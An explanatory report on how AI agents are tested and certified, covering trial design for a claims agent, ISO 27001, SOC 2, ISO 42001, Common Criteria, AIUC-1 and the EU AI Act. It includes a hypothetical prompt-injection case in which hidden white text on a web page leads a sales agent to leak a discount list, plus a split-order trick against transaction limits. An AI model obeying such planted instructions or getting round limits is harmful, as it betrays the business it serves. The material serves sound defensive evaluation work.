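Much of this debate concerns models rather than agents. Approval of leading models could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but the valve buyer would learn almost nothing from it about false delivery dates. Buyers dealing with ordinary commercial agents can also limit their losses by starting with a small order, so compulsory approval is harder to justify for those agents. Approval seems most suitable where an agent has a narrow task and could seriously hurt someone, as in medicine.

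### What a trial of a claims-handling agent would need

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle home-insurance claims of up to $5,000. The natural comparison group is the staff who do the job now, because the agent's error rate would mean little without theirs. The insurer could assign each new claim at random to the agent or to a member of staff, since managers might give the agent the easy claims if they chose.

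The endpoint could be the share of claims with a serious error, meaning that the handler wrongly paid or refused the claim, or set a payment more than 10% too high or too low. Experienced adjusters would grade every claim without knowing who had handled it, using a scoring guide written before the trial. The FDA is considering a similar guide for medical devices, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Customer satisfaction would be a poor endpoint, because an agent could score well by paying everyone.

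The sample size depends on how much worse than staff the agent may be. Assume that staff make serious errors in 5% of claims, which the insurer would have to check in a pilot, and that it will tolerate an agent up to two percentage points worse. The number of claims needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,500.

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an agent that is really two points worse to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives an agent that is exactly as good as the staff a 90% chance of passing. If the insurer tolerates a difference of only one point, it needs four times as many claims, about 10,000 in each group.

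In a shadow deployment, the agent and the staff would both handle the same claims, but only the staff's decisions would count, so no customer would suffer from the agent's mistakes. If the agent made a serious error that the staff avoided in 3% of claims, and the staff made one that the agent avoided in another 3%, the insurer would need about 1,600 claims in total instead of 5,000. But the agent would not deal with claimants, so the trial would not show whether it asks for missing documents or how people behave when they know that software is deciding.

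These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for an agent. An agent that misreads the hail clause in a policy will misread it for every house that the same storm damages. If claims arrive in batches of 20 and the correlation between errors within a batch is 0.05, the insurer needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many claims.

Rare disasters need an even larger sample. The insurer would have to see about 30,000 claims without a leak to be 95% confident that the agent sends one customer's private file to another customer in fewer than one claim in 10,000. Fraud needs a separate test, because a claimant who finds a working prompt injection will use it again and tell others. The insurer could hire specialists to attack the agent for a fixed number of hours and count the false claims it pays.

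The agent also has to stay the same throughout the randomised trial, which would take ten weeks at 500 suitable claims a week. A new version of the model could come out before the trial ended.

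## How do ISO 27001, SOC 2 and security product certification work, and what would they miss?

Most business software goes on sale without any regulator's approval, so corporate customers often ask a supplier for an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Both come from outside audits of how a company manages security, and neither audit has to include a test of the company's AI agent. Under Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying security products, evaluators test the product itself, but the result holds only for the settings in which they examined it.

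### What an ISO 27001 certificate covers

To meet ISO 27001, a management system standard, a company first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, known as its scope. It then lists the risks to the information within that scope, judges how likely and how harmful each one is, and decides which to reduce and which to accept. The standard doesn't set a scoring method or a maximum level of risk. The valve supplier might score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and act on any risk that scores 10 or more. A risk that scores 8 could stay as it is if the manager responsible accepts it.

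Next, the company chooses controls, measures that reduce the risks, such as backups or limits on who can open a file. It compares its choices with a list in Annex A of the standard. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, down from 114 in 2013, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. The company records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability. High Table's *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability* quotes the clause that requires the company to list the controls it needs, justify them, record whether it has implemented them, and justify leaving out any control in Annex A.

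Many exclusions are sensible. A company whose staff all work from home has little use for rules about office doors. But High Table, which sells help with certification, notes that a company can get certified with very few of the Annex A controls, so customers often ask for the Statement as well as the certificate.

The Dutch software company Visma Verzuim publishes its *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023), which has a row for each control, with columns for whether it applies, why, and its current status. The scope includes customer information in the development, hosting and support of the company's online products, so a customer can tell that those products are inside the certified system. If the valve supplier had certified only its head office, its certificate would show the same ISO number but be almost useless to someone dealing with its sales agent.

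An outside certifier then audits the company in two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the documents, including the risk assessment and the Statement, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documents. The company must fix any major failing, such as never having done an internal audit, before it gets the certificate. For a minor failing, it needs an acceptable plan to fix it. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

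An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and the supplier needs a full reassessment to renew. Between audits, the supplier can change its products without a new certificate. It could give its agent a new model the week after an audit, and the auditors might not find out until a year later.

### The accreditation chain

ISO writes the standard but does not certify anyone. Certifiers issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands, check the certifiers. The accreditation body reviews a certifier's files and accompanies its auditors on some client visits. It applies ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, which adds rules for information security.

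These rules change too. After the 2024 edition of 27006-1 came out, certifiers had 24 months to gain accreditation to it, according to RvA's *New version information security management systems ISO/IEC 27006* (2024).

The valve buyer relies on a chain of three assurances. The accreditation body vouches for the certifier, the certifier vouches for the supplier's security management, and the supplier vouches for its agent. The buyer can check the first in the accreditation body's register and the second by asking the certifier, but has only the supplier's word for the third.

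### What a SOC 2 report adds

A SOC 2 report is an attestation by an independent accounting firm under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The auditor gives an opinion, not a certificate, though people often call it "SOC 2 certification", and the report can run to well over 100 pages. The company describes its system and controls, and the auditor compares these with the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Control Institute's *Availability Criteria (A1)* explains that security is compulsory and the company chooses whether to add any of the other four.

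For a type 1 report, the auditor considers only whether the controls are well designed on a single date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often several months or a year. If the supplier requires a manager to approve every new permission for the agent, an auditor preparing a type 1 report would check that the rule makes sense. For a type 2 report, the auditor would also pick some of the permissions granted during the period and look for the approvals.

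The auditor lists each test and any exceptions (cases where a control failed), then gives one of four overall opinions. The examples below are invented.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Possible finding at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified ("clean") | The description is fair and the controls met the criteria | One of 25 departing employees kept access for two extra days |
| Qualified | The same, except for a stated problem | Staff missed every deadline for fixing serious flaws |
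| Adverse | Problems are so widespread that the company failed most of the criteria | Nobody reviewed access, software changes or security alerts |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion | The supplier kept no records |

A clean opinion can come with exceptions. Linford & Co's *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions?* calls this "quite common". Disclaimers are extremely rare, according to Keiter's *Types of Audit Opinions in SOC 2 Reports*. Auditors also work from samples, so they can miss failures. If a supplier removes access late for 5% of departing employees, an auditor who checks 25 of them has a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of finding no late removals.

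QuesTek, an American company that sells software for designing materials, received a qualified opinion much like the one in the table. Its policy was to scan for security flaws every month, hire experts to attack its systems every year, and fix serious flaws by set deadlines. QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) covers three months from November 2023. During that time, the company missed the deadline for all three high-severity flaws the experts found and all 24 the scans found. The auditor concluded that the company had failed four of the security criteria.

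An ISO 27001 certificate doesn't include this kind of detail, so the SOC 2 report is more useful to a customer. But QuesTek missed deadlines it had set for itself. With longer deadlines, it might have earned a clean opinion despite the same unfixed flaws, unless the auditor had rejected the deadlines as badly designed. The report was also late, since the auditor signed it in July 2024, almost five months after the period it covered ended.

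A clean SOC 2 report on an AI product can omit what matters most to its users, which is whether the AI's output is accurate. ContractPod Technologies sells contract-management software that includes Leah, an AI analyst that reads contracts and fills in key dates and obligations. Its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) gives a clean opinion on security, availability and confidentiality for a full year. The company did not include processing integrity, the category that covers whether a system's processing is complete and accurate. The opinion gives a law firm some assurance that its contracts are safe with ContractPod, but it does not cover whether Leah reads a renewal date correctly.

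Both reports also leave out the cloud host, which is Amazon for QuesTek and Microsoft for ContractPod. The auditors assumed that the host had suitable controls without examining them. An auditor could treat the maker of an agent's model in the same way. The auditors also assumed that customers would do their part, such as managing their users' access. Both reports are available online, but their terms restrict them to customers, business partners, regulators and others with enough knowledge to interpret them.

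### The same model applied to AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the management-system approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Its purpose, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), is to set up policies, objectives and processes for doing so responsibly. A company again defines a scope, assesses risks and writes a Statement of Applicability. It must also consider how its AI could affect people and society, and decide how to test its systems, but it chooses the tests and the pass marks itself. The supplier could meet the testing requirement by checking whether its agent quotes the right price, without exposing it to an attacker.

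At first, certifiers had no common rules for this work. BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked auditors and a shortage of qualified ones. Hundreds of British firms were offering AI assurance, and many of the services came from AI developers. The warning may be right, but BSI itself certifies companies to ISO 42001, so it stands to gain if customers avoid unaccredited competitors.

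ISO (2025) responded with ISO/IEC 42006, a set of rules for these certifiers. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, one year of experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. Certifiers may not advise their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their clients' internal audits, even under another name. If a client withholds source code or other confidential material, the certifier must decide whether it can still do a proper audit, and refuse to go ahead if it cannot.

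Experienced auditors are still scarce, so until the end of 2027 the rules let an audit team leader count past ISO 27001 audits in place of the required ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Someone with long experience in information security but little in AI could therefore lead the audit of an AI developer.

Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, cautions that ISO 42006 covers only audits against ISO 42001, although people sometimes mistake it for a standard for all AI audits. The certificate must include a notice that it does not authorise the company to label its products. The supplier could therefore advertise a certified AI management system, but it couldn't label its sales agent "ISO 42001 certified". ISO allows a separate product certification scheme to use the certificate so that auditors need not repeat the same checks, but that scheme would have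 to add the tests of the product.

### Three good audits and a hijacked agent

Suppose the valve supplier's agent reads customers' web pages to work out which valves fit their equipment. A competitor poses as a customer and puts up a page with a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI agent that reads it to attach the supplier's full discount list to its reply. The agent treats the line as an instruction and sends the list, which could happen even if the supplier had passed all three audits the month before.

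| Audit | What the auditors found | Why the attack still worked |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | The supplier gave hidden instructions a likelihood of 2 and a harm of 4, so the score was 8 and a manager accepted the risk | The supplier followed its own method, but the likelihood was too low |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The supplier had an AI policy and had tested the agent on 200 enquiries, of which it answered 98% correctly | None of the enquiries involved a hostile web page |
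| SOC 2, type 2 | Staff access, software changes and security scans were in order, with no exceptions | The agent used only access that a manager had approved |

This could have happened even with careful auditors. An auditor who knew about the attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser might well have challenged the likelihood score. The supplier would then have had to reconsider its assessment, but the auditor would not necessarily have tested the agent by attacking it.

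The audits would still be of some use to the buyer. A supplier with working logs and a named person in charge of incidents is more likely to notice that the list has leaked, and ISO 27001 requires the supplier to look for the cause and correct it. The supplier could also write a suitable control of its own, such as software that blocks the agent from sending any price file outside the company. A SOC 2 auditor could test that control and report the result, but only if the supplier had thought to include it.

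### The proposed changes to SOC 2

The AICPA's proposed revision of the SOC 2 criteria would at least draw companies' and auditors' attention to the problem. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft, published in October 2026, adds material on AI governance, monitoring of models, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and automated decisions. The draft would also merge overlapping criteria to make reports easier to read. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If it adopts the new criteria, they will apply to audits that start on or after December 31, 2027, although companies could use them earlier.

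Prompt manipulation would be added as a "point of focus", something to consider when judging whether a company meets a broader criterion. Under the existing criteria, a company's controls do not have to address every point of focus, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. If that stays the same, one supplier could address prompt manipulation by hiring people to attack its agent, another could do so by training staff, and both might get clean opinions. The customer would have to read the auditor's tests to see the difference.

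In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). These could matter just as much for agents, since a customer needs to know which model and tools the auditor's opinion covers. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA is also backing a separate AI certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

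### Do audited companies have fewer breaches?

Nobody has shown convincingly that ISO 27001 or SOC 2 reduces security breaches. Audited companies still suffer them. Okta, which manages logins for thousands of other companies, had an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report when an attacker got into its customer-support system in 2023. We can't tell from one case whether breaches would have been more common without the audits, and there is little public data for a fair comparison.

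The best-known favourable figure concerns Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that prescribes specific technical measures, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. ISO 27001, by contrast, lets a company choose its controls. Organisations that sign up to Cyber Essentials may also have been more careful already, so the scheme probably accounts for only part of the difference.

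A simple comparison of breach rates could make certification look harmful when it helps, because audited companies may be better at noticing breaches. Suppose certification cuts the yearly risk of a breach from 4% to 3%. If certified companies detect 90% of their breaches and the others detect 60%, the recorded rates will be 2.7% for certified companies and 2.4% for the others. Companies that hold valuable data are also more likely both to be asked for a certificate and to be attacked. A better study would follow similar companies before and after certification and use a measure that does not depend on their own detection, such as stolen data that turns up for sale.

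*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017), a study of data breaches at American hospitals, found that security technology did less good where hospitals had adopted it largely for show. The study did not cover ISO 27001 or SOC 2, but a company that wants a certificate only because a customer demanded one could easily have the same problem.

### Common Criteria and the evaluated configuration

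Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is closer to what the buyer needs because evaluators examine a particular version of a product. Governments use it when they buy products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The maker, or a consultant it hires, writes a security target, which defines the product, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions the maker says it has. A licensed laboratory then checks those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

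The traditional assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1 the laboratory does basic tests of the product's functions. At EAL4 it also examines the design and some of the source code, and looks for weaknesses that a moderately capable attacker could use. EAL7 calls for mathematical methods to verify the design. A higher level means a more thorough check of the claims in the security target, but those claims can be modest, so a product with a high level may still offer little protection.

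Microsoft's Windows 2000, the classic example, received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro soon pointed out that this meant little for ordinary users. The evaluation followed requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break security, but most people were connecting Windows 2000 to the internet, where they faced deliberate, hostile attacks. The certificate also applied only to the system with a particular service pack and patch, and Microsoft had already been selling the next version, Windows XP, for a year.

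A customer who saw only "EAL4" would not know any of this, although Microsoft could fairly reply that the evaluation documents disclosed it. A customer who installed the next update would also leave the evaluated configuration, meaning the exact version and settings that the laboratory had examined, so customers have to choose between the certified version and the latest security fixes.

One remedy is for buyers to write the requirements. In a protection profile, a government or group of users lists the threats that every product of a certain kind must resist, so a maker can't leave out the difficult ones. The United States now evaluates commercial products against such profiles rather than by numbered level. A profile for sales agents could list hidden instructions in web pages as a threat and require a fixed number of attacks. Because an agent may resist an attack nine times and fail on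 the tenth, the laboratory would have to repeat each attack and report how often it succeeds.

Certifying only the evaluated configuration would be a bigger problem for agents than it was for Windows, because small changes to an agent are so easy to make. The laboratory might test the supplier's agent with access to ten approved websites and no way to send files. If the supplier later gave the agent access to the whole web and an email tool, the certificate would still be accurate about the version tested, but the buyer would be dealing with a different version. A verification design such as ATI would at least let the buyer detect this by comparing the agent's configuration with the one on the certificate before placing an order.

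## What do the new certificates for AI agents test?

AIUC-1, the most developed certificate for AI agents, requires outsiders to attack the agent itself, which nobody did in the valve supplier's three audits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in mid-2025. An outside auditor checks the policies and safeguards of the company seeking certification, and AIUC tests how the agent behaves, often with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats its tests at least every three months and requires a full audit every year.

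### What a company has to show

The July 15, 2026 release has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC sent the text to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, with AIUC's *Response to Consultation* on the use of AI in finance.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Resist prompt injection |
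| Safety | 12 | Stay off topics outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Avoid inventing facts |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Refuse to help with cyberattacks or weapons |

Only six of the 51 call for regular tests by an outside party. These cover hostile inputs, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, other high risks the company has identified, invented facts, and the agent's use of tools. Most of the rest concern safeguards, policies and records. The auditor can compare many of these with the real product. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for this work, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs.

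The valve buyer would care most about the test for invented facts, because it could catch an agent that makes up delivery dates. However, AIUC-1 does not require an agent to do its job well.

The main evidence for the two requirements on cyberattacks and weapons is test results from the developer of the underlying model. This is partly reasonable, because a company such as a valve supplier would struggle to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. But Gringras found that a scaffold can change a model's measured safety, so these results are weaker evidence about the finished agent than about the model.

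Two of the optional requirements concern human control. One is to flag high-risk outputs for a person to review, and the other is to let users pause, stop or redirect the agent, so a certified agent may give its users no way to stop it. The company must still have plans for serious failures, and AIUC suggests that these include a way to freeze the system. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC goes further than its own standard, proposing that a bank's staff should be able to pause any agent and that the bank should test whether this works.

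### From one requirement to its test

Requirement D003 covers tool calls, the steps in which an agent looks something up or takes an action. The company must prevent calls that perform unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond the agent's job. D004 requires an outside test of those safeguards. AIUC illustrates both requirements with an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. The right-hand column below applies them to the valve supplier, with invented details.

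| Item | What AIUC-1 calls for | At the valve supplier |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that restrict and check tool calls | The agent can read stock, send quotes and confirm orders, and nothing else |
| D003.2 | Limits on the rate or value of transactions | The software blocks any order over $50,000 |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | A log lists every order and who asked for it |
| D003.4 (supplemental) | Human approval for sensitive actions | A manager approves each new customer's first order |
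| D004.1 | Outside tests of tool calls, at least every three months | A tester asks for a $90,000 order, then for two orders of $45,000 |

The auditor would check the settings and logs, and the tester would try to get round them. Under ISO 27001, the supplier's manager could accept the risk of a hijacked agent without anyone trying to hijack it, but D004 does not allow this for tool calls.

The two $45,000 orders repeat the trick from the simulated bank, and the supplier's software would let both through. Whether the tester records a failure depends on what the rule is supposed to prevent. The agent has failed if the supplier wants a manager to see every large commitment to a customer, but it has done nothing wrong if the limit applies only to single orders. The supplier defines the agent's intended scope, so it can influence what counts as a failure.

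Neither D003 nor D004 sets a number of attempts or a maximum failure rate. AIUC recommends documenting each assessment's pass criteria, findings, any fixes and retest results. A buyer needs that record to compare two certified agents, since a pass after 20 attempts is weaker evidence than a pass after 2,000.

Testing under AIUC-1 might also have caught the hidden instruction that made the supplier's agent send out its discount list. Another requirement, B001, calls for hostile testing at least once a quarter and gives prompt injection as an example. But it does not specify where the tester should put the malicious text, so a tester who only typed hostile messages into the chat window could miss an attack hidden in a customer's web page.

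### New rules for agents that write code

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, the April 15, 2026 update changed or added 14 requirements and 23 controls and put more weight on approved tools, verified identities and monitoring of third parties. Revisions do not always make the standard stricter. In the first quarter of 2026, AIUC merged two requirements into others.

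The July release includes two requirements that mainly concern coding agents. The first, A008, covers secrets such as passwords and access keys. The company should detect secrets that users paste into prompts, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and safely store any that the agent needs. Otherwise, a database password that a developer pastes into a prompt could end up in a file that the whole company can read.

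The second, B010, covers security flaws in the code itself. AIUC's examples include safe ways to query a database and the use of established login software instead of the agent's own invention. The company should also guard against risky software packages. Coding agents sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. AIUC suggests checking that a package exists before the agent includes it. That check would prevent some broken programs, but it would not stop an attacker who had already registered the name. AIUC also suggests steering agents away from packages whose names imitate popular ones.

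### Cursor's certificate

The maker of Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI agents, announced its certificate in August 2026. Moras's *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* describes how Schellman, a cybersecurity auditor, examined the company's controls, and how evaluators tested its agents in two rounds with several thousand scenarios. The scenarios included ordinary and hostile requests. Some tested whether the agent would write insecure code, run unsafe commands or delete data.

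The evaluators tested Cursor's agents together with their safeguards, including rules (standing instructions for the agent), hooks (automatic checks around its actions) and Auto-review, which assesses risky commands before they run. This is better evidence than a test of the model alone, because the test covers software that can block a bad decision. But organisations write their own rules and hooks, so a small firm that has written none may have weaker protection than the setup that passed.

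The public announcement leaves out most of what a customer would need to judge the result:

| | What Cursor announced | What a customer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "Key agent surfaces", including the code editor and cloud agents | The full list, with versions |
| Configuration | A "representative enterprise configuration" | Which model, rules and hooks the evaluators used |
| Tests | Two rounds and several thousand scenarios | How many scenarios covered each risk |
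| Result | Cursor passed | The pass mark, and the number and severity of failures |

Moras writes that Cursor's safeguards held, which could mean that they never failed or that they failed rarely enough to pass. Suppose the agent failed 40 of 4,000 scenarios, a 99% pass rate. If all 40 failures came from 200 scenarios about deleting data, the agent failed a fifth of those, which a company would want to know before giving Cursor access to its live databases.

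The reason for the two rounds is also unclear. Cursor may have failed some tests, fixed the problems and tried again, which would be a good use of testing, or the second round may have covered different products or risks. The reason affects how a customer should read the result, because an agent can improve on the attacks it failed without getting better at resisting new ones.

Cursor offers its report, with the scope and detailed results, to customers through an online portal. A large company considering Cursor should ask for the missing details before relying on the announcement.

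### Who decides what the "agent" is?

The company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate chooses which agent AIUC and the auditor examine, and with which tools, data and setting. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, explains this in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent".

Suppose the valve supplier has one agent that reads out a price list and another that confirms orders. The first would be easier to certify because it can do less damage. The supplier could certify only that one and advertise "AIUC-1 certified AI", and a buyer might assume that the certificate covered the agent taking its $50,000 order. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributed to AIUC-1, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. That is good practice, but a company that wants a certificate quickly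 has a reason to start with whichever agent is easiest to certify.

A good remedy, proposed in AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board, is for an assessment to define the whole system, including model versions, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, links to other agents and points where a human must approve. The valve buyer could ask for this list and compare it with the agent it is dealing with. If the report describes an agent that reads price lists, the buyer should not count it as evidence of how an agent handles orders.

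Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Vendors choose their auditors, who may be less thorough in order to win repeat business. AIUC has a conflict of interest because it also sells insurance for certified agents, although its founders argue that having to pay claims gives them a reason to be strict.

### Auditors, certificate holders and the accountants' offer

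Schellman was the first authorised auditor. BSI offers the audit of operational controls in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. All three get their authority for this work from AIUC, whereas ISO 42001 certifiers answer to separate accreditation bodies.

Most organisations take four to eight weeks to complete the assessment, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in a company's policies and safeguards and help to fix them, then run the technical tests. This help probably makes some agents safer, and a company without security specialists may need it. But ISO 42006 forbids certifiers to give their clients such help, because they might end up judging their own advice.

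Several companies besides Cursor have announced certificates. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced in May that its agents were certified. BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, followed in November, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. Both companies say they were the first in their category. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became the first policyholder backed by AIUC-1 in February, according to AgentCertified.

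Companies sometimes claim more for the certificate than AIUC does. Fieldguide says the certificate validates that its agents "operate safely" in demanding audit work. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification normally shows that something meets specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety. It added that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has set up the product properly. AIUC's description is more accurate. For example, an accounting firm that gives Fieldguide's agents broad access to client files creates a risk that the original test may not have covered.

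Endorsements don't help much in judging the tests either. Schellman credits AIUC-1 to a consortium of more than 60 security leaders, and Sensiba puts the number at more than 250. Their support suggests that large customers want such a certificate, but it doesn't show that certified agents cause fewer losses.

In October 2026, the AICPA, a professional body for accountants, launched a joint offering with AIUC. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that it combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. The SOC 2 part could give a customer evidence about the supplier's staff, systems and security, and the AIUC-1 part could give evidence about the agent's behaviour. Companies can use the joint offering to have their agents tested before the AICPA finalises its revised SOC 2 criteria, which are still a draft.

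Bramwell reports that the two organisations call the combined SOC 2 audit and AIUC-1 tests the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. How comprehensive the review is will depend on what each part covers, so a customer would need to compare the two scopes. If the audit examined a supplier's whole online service but the tests covered only one agent, the supplier's other agents would have no test results.

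### The Cloud Security Alliance's own scheme

The Cloud Security Alliance also runs STAR for AI, which grew out of its public register of cloud companies' security practices. The programme opened in October 2025 with two levels. At level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about its AI controls and publishes the answers. At level 2, it also needs an ISO 42001 certificate, and an automated tool scores its questionnaire. The questions come from a list of 243 control objectives. AIUC-1 has only 51 requirements, but the longer list does not mean more thorough testing of the agent.

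STAR for AI mainly covers how a company manages AI. A supplier could describe its protections against prompt injection in detail without any outsider trying to get past them. AIUC-1 includes outside testing, so it gives a buyer better evidence of how an agent behaves under attack. But anyone can read a company's STAR answers and compare them with a competitor's, while Cursor's detailed AIUC-1 results are available only through its portal. The best arrangement for a buyer would combine AIUC-1's outside testing with STAR's public record.

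### Telling a certification scheme from a logo

A company can put "certified AI agent" on its website without anyone's permission, and even the name AIUC can cause confusion because the initials also stand for AI Usage Classification, an unrelated system for disclosing how much AI was used to make something. *Discover the AI Usage Classifications™ Standard* states that the system is not meant to judge the quality or ethics of AI use, but a buyer who saw only an "AIUC" label on a supplier's website might take it for evidence of testing.

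Other websites use the AIUC-1 name more directly. *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability* repeats the standard's name and slogan on a site separate from AIUC's own. The Trust Builders' *AIUC-1, independent AI agent certification* advertises help preparing for an audit and mentions "AIUC-licensed assessors". AgentCertified's name sounds like a certificate, though its article on AIUC-1 discusses the standard's limits. A link to one of these sites does not show that an agent has passed anything.

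Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles* calls itself an unofficial guide with no affiliation to AIUC-1, and CraftedTrust says its explanation of the standard is not a claim to be certified.

A buyer can make three checks before giving a certificate any weight:

1. **Could an agent fail?** The issuer should publish its requirements and explain how it tests them. AIUC-1 passes this check, although its text leaves out the pass marks. A usage label does not, because it only describes how someone used AI.
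2. **Does the issuer confirm it?** The buyer should find the issuer's website independently, without following the link beside the logo, and ask whether the certificate is current. It should also look up the auditor. AIUC publishes a list of accredited auditors, so a buyer can check whether a firm's "licensed assessors" are on it.
3. **Does it cover this agent?** The supplier should provide a report, or at least a summary, that names the agent, its version and tools, the date of the latest test and any failures. The valve buyer should look for the agent that confirms orders.

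A supplier that has only a logo to show will find the third check the hardest to pass. It may have good reasons to keep the details of successful attacks confidential, since publishing them could help other attackers. It has much less reason to hide which agent was tested or when. If it refuses to share even those facts, the buyer should treat the agent as untested.

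## What do governments and official standards bodies require or plan?

The European Union will require a CE mark on some AI agents from December 2027, but in most cases the agent's supplier will award the mark to itself. The United States, Britain, Singapore and the United Nations' telecommunications agency have started voluntary projects on agents or on AI testing, but none of these projects issues certificates for agents.

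### When EU law treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited tenders for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

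Most of the Act's demands on product quality apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a list of sensitive uses. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the areas on that list as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

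| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The valve supplier's sales agent | No | Sales between businesses are not on the list |
| The home-insurance claims agent | Probably not | The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies |
| An agent that ranks job applicants | Yes | Employment is on the list |
| An insulin program like UpDoc | Yes, if its medical-device class needs outside assessment | Product law |

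The second row shows how specific the list is. An agent that wrongly refuses to pay for a burnt kitchen can seriously harm a family, but the high-risk rules would probably not apply to it.

A system whose use is on the list is also exempt from the rules if it poses no significant risk. An agent that only puts job applications into a common layout might qualify. The provider has to write down why the system qualifies and register it in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see this assessment.

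Under the European Commission's draft, whether a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. A system marketed for almost any task, without consistent limits, is high-risk. The provider can't avoid this by forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service if its advertising promotes them. A browser agent advertised for "any office task" could therefore be high-risk because ranking job applicants is an office task, even if most customers only use it to book flights. This could affect several products in the AI Agent Index.

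A provider also could not easily avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole, so one agent that reads applications and another that scores them would count as one system.

The draft may still change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even that version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

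### How a provider awards itself a CE mark

A recruitment company that builds an agent to rank job applicants is the agent's provider, so it must manage the agent's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, and make the agent accurate and secure enough for its purpose. A person must be able to interrupt the agent with a stop button or something similar, which is optional under AIUC-1.

The company collects its evidence in the technical documentation. This describes the agent's purpose, design and data, and includes the test methods and signed, dated test reports. The company then carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the agent meets the requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out three checks for a provider that assesses itself:

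1. Its quality management system meets the Act's rules.
2. The technical documentation shows that the agent meets the requirements.
3. The way it designed the agent, and its plan for monitoring the agent after sale, match the documentation.

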